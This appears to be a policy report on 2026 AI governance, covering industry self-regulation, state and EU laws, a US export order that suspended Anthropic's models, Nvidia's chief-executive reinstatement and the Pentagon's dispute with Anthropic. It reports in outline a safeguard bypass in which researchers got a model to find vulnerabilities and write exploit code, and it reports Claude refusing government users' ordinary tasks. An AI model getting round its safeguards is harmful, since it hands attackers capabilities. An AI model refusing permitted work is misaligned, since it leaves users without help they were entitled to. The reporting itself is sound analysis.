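OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning their own organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would coordinate tests before release and reports of incidents. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, so the talks were under way before the alarms of September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan by mid-July. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

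The proposed SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects the brokers and fines those who break the rules. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it, and that nobody would oversee SAFA.

The objection is strong because FINRA gets most of its power from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a business. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A lab that left SAFA after a bad test result could keep selling its models, and a lab that never joined would not face the test. The administration has people who understand the difference, including Jay Clayton, who leads its task force and chaired the SEC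 from 2017 to 2020.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that independent standards and audits are better than a regulator that the White House controls. Worry about White House control is reasonable after the Supreme Court's decision on dismissals. An agency that a president can redirect overnight might protect the labs under one administration and punish them for disloyalty under the next. But SAFA would depend on the labs' money instead of on the president, and would still need somebody to enforce its decisions.

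### California, New York and Europe

Other governments have passed binding laws in the meantime. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices, and gives public bodies some means of checking. Ziosi describes this as "trust but verify" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The European Union's AI Act goes further.

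| Law | When it applies | What it requires | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test for serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
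| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or later | Assess risks, keep records and provide human oversight | The same |

No lab appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws. New York's law does not apply yet, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only a few months. Ziosi treats some basic questions about California's law as still open, including which companies it should cover and how the state should sort through incident reports. The law may prove useful in lawsuits before it leads to any fines. People suing OpenAI over one of the 2026 intrusions have cited it in their complaint.

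The size of the fines matters too. A million-dollar fine under SB 53 is trivial for a large lab, which would obey the law mainly to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be significant even for a large lab. For Anthropic, it would be about $2 billion.

These laws offer a rough test of Lindblom's theory that governments hold back for fear of losing investment. The EU, which has very few frontier labs, passed the strictest law first, then put off part of it once its leaders began to worry about falling behind. In California, which has the most to lose, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before the state accepted SB 53. SB 1047 would have made developers build in a way to shut down their models and let the state sue over serious harm. So fear of losing investment doesn't stop governments from regulating, though it may make them choose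 milder rules. Two governments are too few to settle the question, and the EU also had a practical reason for its delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want more AI regulation than their federal government has given them. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. The pause was more popular even though it is more drastic, perhaps because the mention of data centres drew in people who mainly object to one being built near them. Independent safety standards were more popular than either, with 86% support in the Quinnipiac University poll.

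By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law. Anthropic's six-week training delay was the closest thing to a pause, and the closest thing to independent standards was auditors whom the companies would choose themselves.

This is a failure of political accountability even though elected officials made the decisions. Polls record what people favour but not how much they care about it, and a president can ignore a large majority if few of its members vote on the issue. The midterm elections may have improved accountability a little, since both parties' candidates had to talk about AI, but Trump was not on the ballot.

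### The case for waiting

People who defend waiting say that a rule written too early will probably target the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act supports their argument. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems by use and barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and lawmakers had to add a new set of rules before they could pass the act. If they had finished sooner, the law might have missed the most important AI systems of the decade. A mistaken rule is also hard to remove, because companies build departments around it and the people who work in them want to keep it.

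Early rules can also favour companies that are already large. If complying with a safety law cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while the expense would be minor for Anthropic. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 1% of revenue.

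On this view, a voluntary accord is a sensible way to gain experience. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Congress can copy the companies' controls into law if they work, and will have avoided imposing them on everyone if they fail.

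A simple calculation shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a proposed rule has an even chance of being well designed, and that a good rule would bring society a benefit of 10 while a bad one would do harm of 6. Adopting it now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the rule is good, so the government could drop it if it isn't. If the rule is good, the delay allows harm of size *h* that it would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (10 − *h*) on average, which is more than 2 if *h* is less than 6. The defenders of waiting are therefore right unless the year's delay is very harmful.

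Collingridge's dilemma changes the result. If the industry has become so entrenched after a year that even a good rule achieves only half as much, waiting is worth 0.5 × (5 − *h*), which is better than acting now only if *h* is less than 1. The numbers are invented, but the case for waiting depends on the technology staying fairly easy to change and on the government learning something in the meantime. If the government learns nothing, it will face the same uncertain choice a year later with more harm already done.

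Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct and to look for mistakes early, rather than wait to act. Disclosure rules like California's fit that advice quite well, since the state can tighten or drop them as the reports come in. The reporting requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025 also fit it. Had he kept it, his officials would have had twenty months of evidence by the time he met with the labs to sign the accord.

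## Direct orders from governments

The US government has been slow to write general rules for AI, but it can direct a single company within hours, without a new law. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all users worldwide. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated a chief executive six days after saying it did not intend to, and President Trump claimed credit.

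### Powers that already exist

Export control is the quickest of these powers to use. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending a product or technology abroad, and can then refuse to grant it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, so the controls can apply inside a company's own offices. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company that objects has few legal arguments apart from constitutional ones.

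The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president collect information from industry and make companies fill government orders ahead of others. President Biden used it to require AI labs to report their largest training runs. A president could also use it to make Nvidia fill the government's orders for AI chips first.

A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, in return for $8.9 billion in subsidies it had already promised but not yet paid. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake gives it little formal control. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded on social media that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan kept his job after visiting the White House. Nobody has shown that Intel gave up the shares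 to protect him, but the episode suggests that a president's public demands can put more pressure on a company than a 10% stake can.

Officials can also charge for a licence. In the same month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, answered questions from House investigators on 2 December 2026 about the administration's expectation of a share. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics say these payments are effectively a tax, but the companies best placed to sue are the ones that wanted the licences. The payments also give the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security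 officials might oppose.

Finally, officials can ask a company to do something without ordering it to. A request leaves few records and nothing for a court to review, but the company knows that the people asking also control licences, contracts and investigations.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relied on cooperation. It directed the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Other agencies were to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly rejected the draft after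 David Sacks raised concerns.

The executive order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the framework voluntary, although Fried writes that the order requires companies to give the government access before release. The text also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That assurance covers only that section, and another leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against a lab without violating the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

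The dates below come from the executive order and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
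| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the export control directive and switches both models off |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The directive came three days after the release, although Fried says it came within a day. Anthropic took 19 days from the start of the controls to restore Fable 5, longer than the two weeks Fortune (2026) reports.

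The directive barred all foreign nationals from the two models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it had to shut out Americans as well.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but its researchers' report still affected the release.

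Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published no analysis that contradicts it.

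The government may have had a better reason to act than the report itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A minor bypass could have been the first sign that someone would eventually reach those abilities. An official who believed this would want to act before anyone succeeded, since a released exploit cannot be recalled. But that argument would apply to almost every powerful model, because no developer can currently make its safeguards impossible to bypass, as Anthropic concedes.

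Officials' public explanations don't make clear what the danger was. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reports.

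To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order harder to understand.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, a significant amount of computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside official testers. The company says some of this continued its existing work. Still, the promises covered most of what the executive order had left voluntary, and Anthropic made them just after losing its best product for 19 days.

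This is fairly good evidence for the view that the state is in charge. Anthropic obeyed an order it opposed, and the order stood until officials were satisfied. But obeying may not have hurt the company much, since the suspension lasted less than three weeks and its other models stayed available. A lab facing a permanent ban might have fought much harder.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process, set out in law, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order did not meet these criteria, and warned that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

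### GPT-5.6 and the European reaction

Days after the directive, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, and OpenAI agreed. Fried reports that only approved partners got access at first, while federal agencies evaluated the model's security.

OpenAI might have limited the release anyway, because labs sometimes choose to do that, as Anthropic had with an earlier Mythos model in April. But OpenAI had also just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. After June, declining looked much riskier. Fear of an export order may well make labs cooperate, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because nobody has written down what the government may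 ask for, how long it may take or how a lab can appeal.

People in Europe were more alarmed by losing access than by the models' possible dangers. Businesses and governments had treated frontier AI as an ordinary commercial service, then lost part of it overnight because of a decision in Washington. A French advisory council described this as the "kill switch" come true and added that digital technologies are "fundamentally an instrument of power". The directive treated all foreigners alike, so a German hospital lost access just as a Chinese military laboratory using the models would have.

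Fried recommends that European organisations consider how much they rely on a few suppliers and how easily they could move their work elsewhere. That would help if one American lab went offline, but much less if Washington restricted several labs at once. A downloadable model would keep running, but a European company that wanted the strongest models would still need an American lab. The European Union can fine Anthropic for what it does in Europe, but it has no authority over the US Commerce Department.

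### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over possible breaches of export controls.

On 17 November, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. According to *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026), Trump had said the day before that he "would not mind" Huang's return, and he became more insistent over the following days. On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly urged the board to take Huang back. The directors reportedly met late that night, and on Monday morning Nvidia announced that they had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

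The company said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or describe their evidence.

Accounts of the president's part in the board's decision differ:

- Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". He would not say whether he had called into the meeting, but said he was "represented at the board", report Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.
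- Semafor, a news site, reported that he had dialled into the meeting himself. It cited one unnamed person.
- Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said after Huang's closed-door testimony on 1 December that Huang had told lawmakers Vice President JD Vance urged the board to reinstate him, according to Lotz (2026), in *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*. On that account, Yee (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board*, reports, the call did not come from Trump.
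- In public two days later, Huang said that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

Several of these could be true at once, since both men may have contacted directors. Huang was not a director that weekend, so he presumably knows about the board's discussions only from others. The directors could settle the question, but none has testified publicly.

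It is also unclear whether the White House changed the outcome. Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on Monday, at $165.57, so before the announcement they were worth about $124, 48% below their October peak. Elon Musk and many other technology founders were demanding Huang's return, and Nvidia staff had signed a petition. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an investment analyst who thought the board "had no choice". Similar pressure from staff and investors restored Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023 without a president's involvement.

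But Huang's departure involved a security concern that shareholders and employees could not resolve, because only the government could tell the directors that its intelligence gave them no reason to worry. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials spent the weekend planning and offered the company assurances.

Those assurances are hard to check. Trump said a "very thorough investigation" had "exonerated" Huang, and ABC News asked the White House which investigation he meant (*'I made the deal'*, 2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also cited the attorney general as saying that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law and that taking him back would not endanger national security. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a person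 can be a security risk without breaking any law, and the investigation of Megaspeed was still going on.

Josh Rudolph, in the German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None* (2026), argues that "the decision was made by one man", who ignored concerns from the Treasury secretary, the secretary of state and some intelligence officials. This probably understates the shareholders' role in the reversal, but Trump made much the same claim when he said the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

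Trump also owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026). The shares gained roughly 34% that Monday, which would add between about $4 million and $20 million to a holding of that size. The White House says outside advisers manage his investments without his direction, and federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind a president. When CNBC asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, he said "Probably so", but added that the long term mattered more.

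A president has reason to want a rising market even if he owns no shares, and the announcement lifted the S&P 500 by about 5%. Trump openly cited the economy in defending Huang's return, which fits Lindblom's account of why governments look after business. The case therefore supports two of the competing accounts of who steers AI. The government influenced who runs the leading chipmaker, but it did so partly because it depended on that company.

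### Smuggled chips and the hearings

Congress was already concerned that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. Nvidia sells most of its chips to manufacturers that build them into computers for data centres and cloud companies. A later buyer can send the computers to China, or keep them in Singapore or Malaysia and rent them to Chinese developers over the internet. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He said the final users were hard to check because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

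That defence has some force, since a manufacturer rarely controls what happens to its products after two or three resales. But Nvidia can choose its customers and ask them more questions. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang announced a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software that helps to locate chips. He conceded at the hearing that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

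Senators of both parties were harsh on Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how Huang had boosted profits by endangering national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

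Huang could answer only the first part of Warren's question. On 4 December two House committees published the 253-page transcript of his closed-door interview, in which he named Trump and Lutnick as his main contacts in the administration. He could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either of them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). If the messages are gone, Congress will have to rely on what the people it is investigating remember.

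### How China directs its labs

China's government has a more regular system for directing AI companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules require such services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard for testing this, developers need at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of questions from a forbidden set but no more than 5% from a harmless one.

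China's Communist Party also works inside companies. Its rules require a party branch wherever three or more members work, and the country's largest technology companies have party committees. Outsiders can rarely tell how much these committees influence a product. The state can also gain influence through a small shareholding. In 2021 state investors bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of its three board seats. By comparison, the US government's 10% stake in Intel came with no board seat.

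The Chinese government can also use public funding to control companies. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Officials had also reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, without publishing any rule. Chinese companies therefore face both published requirements and private instructions.

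The companies still make many of the decisions. The 2023 rules exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a lab can largely decide what to train. Fried cites an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which counts at least seven Chinese developers that offer strong models anyone can download and set prices to undercut American competitors. Companies that compete this hard for users are plainly making their own commercial choices, even if the state can overrule them. The analysis nevertheless treats these companies as tools of the party.

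Fried warns against equating Washington's recent interventions with the Chinese system, since the legal foundations and aims are very different. Chinese labs get more notice of what is required, because they can read most of the test before they take it, whereas Anthropic got a letter on a Friday afternoon. The larger difference is accountability. A Chinese regulator answers to the party, which no court, election or independent newspaper can call to account, while American officials may eventually have to explain their actions to people who are free to reject the explanation.

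### Whether Washington explained itself

The five-question test gives different results for the two American cases.

| Question | The order on Anthropic's models | Huang's return to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The Commerce Department | Formally Nvidia's board; Trump says he persuaded it |
| Must they explain the decision? | Only if Congress or a court insists | Nvidia, yes; Trump, hardly at all |
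| To whom? | Congress, and courts in limited cases | Congress, shareholders and regulators |
| Can that forum impose a consequence? | Congress can change the law or cut the department's budget | Against Nvidia, easily; against Trump, only with great difficulty |
| Do the people affected have a say? | American voters do, foreign users don't | American voters do, foreign users don't |

The June order does worst on the second question. The department could explain its decision to Anthropic privately during negotiations, but that didn't let users or independent experts judge whether the reasons were good. Even if some of the evidence deserved secrecy, officials could have said in general terms what they feared and why other models that performed the same tasks stayed on sale. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, the company that received the order.

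Foreign users did worst on the last question, although the order was aimed at them. So did foreign nationals living in the United States, who pay American taxes but can't vote.

There has been much more questioning in the Nvidia case, but almost all of it has been directed at the company. Huang faced more than 11 hours of closed-door questions on 1 December and a public hearing two days later. California's attorney general has served Nvidia with a subpoena, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly opened an inquiry into whether the company misled investors. Trump has explained himself mostly in interviews he chose to give. He can't run for president again, so voters can punish him only through his party, and removing him would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

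Other officials are easier to question. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. He was one of Huang's main contacts in the administration, and he signed the letter that released Anthropic's models, so the senators could ask him about both cases under oath.

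## The military as buyer and as enforcer

The Pentagon can steer a lab without an export order because it is also a customer. It decides how much to spend, which companies may handle secret material and what uses a contract must allow. In February 2026 it also began to punish a supplier that had refused its terms. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, so court papers use that name.)

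### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied software for it under a contract that managers told staff was worth about $9 million. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest had little effect on what the military could buy. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Palantir became the main one.

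OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year later. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Labs need this clearance to do classified work, so the requirement keeps out competitors and gives the Pentagon some leverage over any lab that holds one.

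Military demand had changed the product too. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Claude Gov also lacks the commercial product's filters for harmful requests.

### Small contracts and a large threat

The contracts are far too small for the Pentagon to direct what the labs develop. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was no more than 2.5% of the company's sales, which were running at about $4 billion a year when it signed. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours. OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million over about a year, or roughly 1.5% of its 2025 revenue.

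The wider defence budget does little to change this. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles. That is less than 2% of the four largest hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure for 2026. Military demand does direct some companies. Palantir gets about half its revenue from governments, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, sells them rocket launches and satellite services on a large scale. But a general-purpose lab that wanted more revenue would gain more by serving programmers than by serving the military.

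Exclusion is a much stronger threat than losing a contract. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because companies that work for the Pentagon would also stop using Claude. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic made this estimate to show a judge how badly the ban would hurt it, so the figure may be high. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company after the ban, worried about being associated with Anthropic.

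### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In lethal autonomous warfare, Claude would identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon without a person making the decision.

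Amodei explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill without supervision. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

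Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

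Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth followed with a post that barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so they would have had to stop renting computing power to Anthropic if they had taken the post literally.

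The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower, covering only work for the Pentagon. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

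| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: the judge blocks the ban | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the ban |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the ban is unlawful | 25 September: the ban is lawful, by two votes to one |
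| Next step | An appeal by the government, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected | Anthropic's request of 13 October for a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled on the posts by Trump and Hegseth and on the designation under section 3252. She could not overturn the designation under section 4713 because Congress reserved those cases for the D.C. Circuit. Michael could therefore announce a week after her August ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

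The two courts saw the danger differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that it could not, because after delivery the company can't alter a model, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more concerned about the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

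Both courts may be right about the facts they stressed. A lab could train a model to refuse a task that a soldier later needs, even if it can't alter the model afterwards. But the refusals that Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The Pentagon also tests each Claude model before using it. These tests can miss problems, but so can tests of any lab's models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

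The courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that this refusal was not protected speech. Lin held that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public, and she had stronger evidence. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without any official calling them a security risk, and Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it in his memo. His email of 4 March also suggests he still wanted a deal. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal designation rather than the two angry posts, which may partly explain why it gave the government's motives less weight.

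Section 4713 is harder to interpret. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is not sabotaging it, but the training could count as manipulation if "otherwise manipulate" covers more than hostile acts like the ones listed before it.

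Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the definition. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

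The statute also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer suggested the obvious alternative in May, which was not to buy Claude. That would not have kept Claude out of the systems that contractors build for the Pentagon, but an ordinary contract clause could have.

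In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the risk is not contained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

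### Who took the work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. After an outcry, it added clearer wording on surveillance.

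Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater". Anthropic wanted limits of its own, whereas OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly restates rules the government had already set for itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if officials later loosen them. That would be a real protection, but OpenAI would still need a way to find out about a breach.

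xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" before Anthropic's deadline. In April 2026 Google reportedly signed a classified agreement on similar terms. It states that Google's models should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Several hundred employees had asked the company to refuse. Their predecessors had won in 2018, when Google was giving up about $9 million and few competitors wanted the work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a longer list of suppliers that also included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

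The military therefore got the terms it wanted from most of the industry, but not from Anthropic. Anthropic's sales have kept growing fast since the ban, although Lin's injunction blocked the ban's broadest parts. The government hasn't fully stopped using Anthropic's models either. News reports that Lin cites describe the National Security Agency deploying the company's Mythos model in April, weeks after Trump ordered every agency to stop.

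### The buyer's case and the maker's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind this charge is good. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and both have to answer for a war that goes badly, while Amodei answers to a board and a trust that no voter chose. Even a veto that the supplier never uses affects operations, because commanders must plan for the possibility. According to Michael's testimony, Anthropic offered exceptions to one of its limits only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask, which a ship's crew would not have time to do with a missile approaching.

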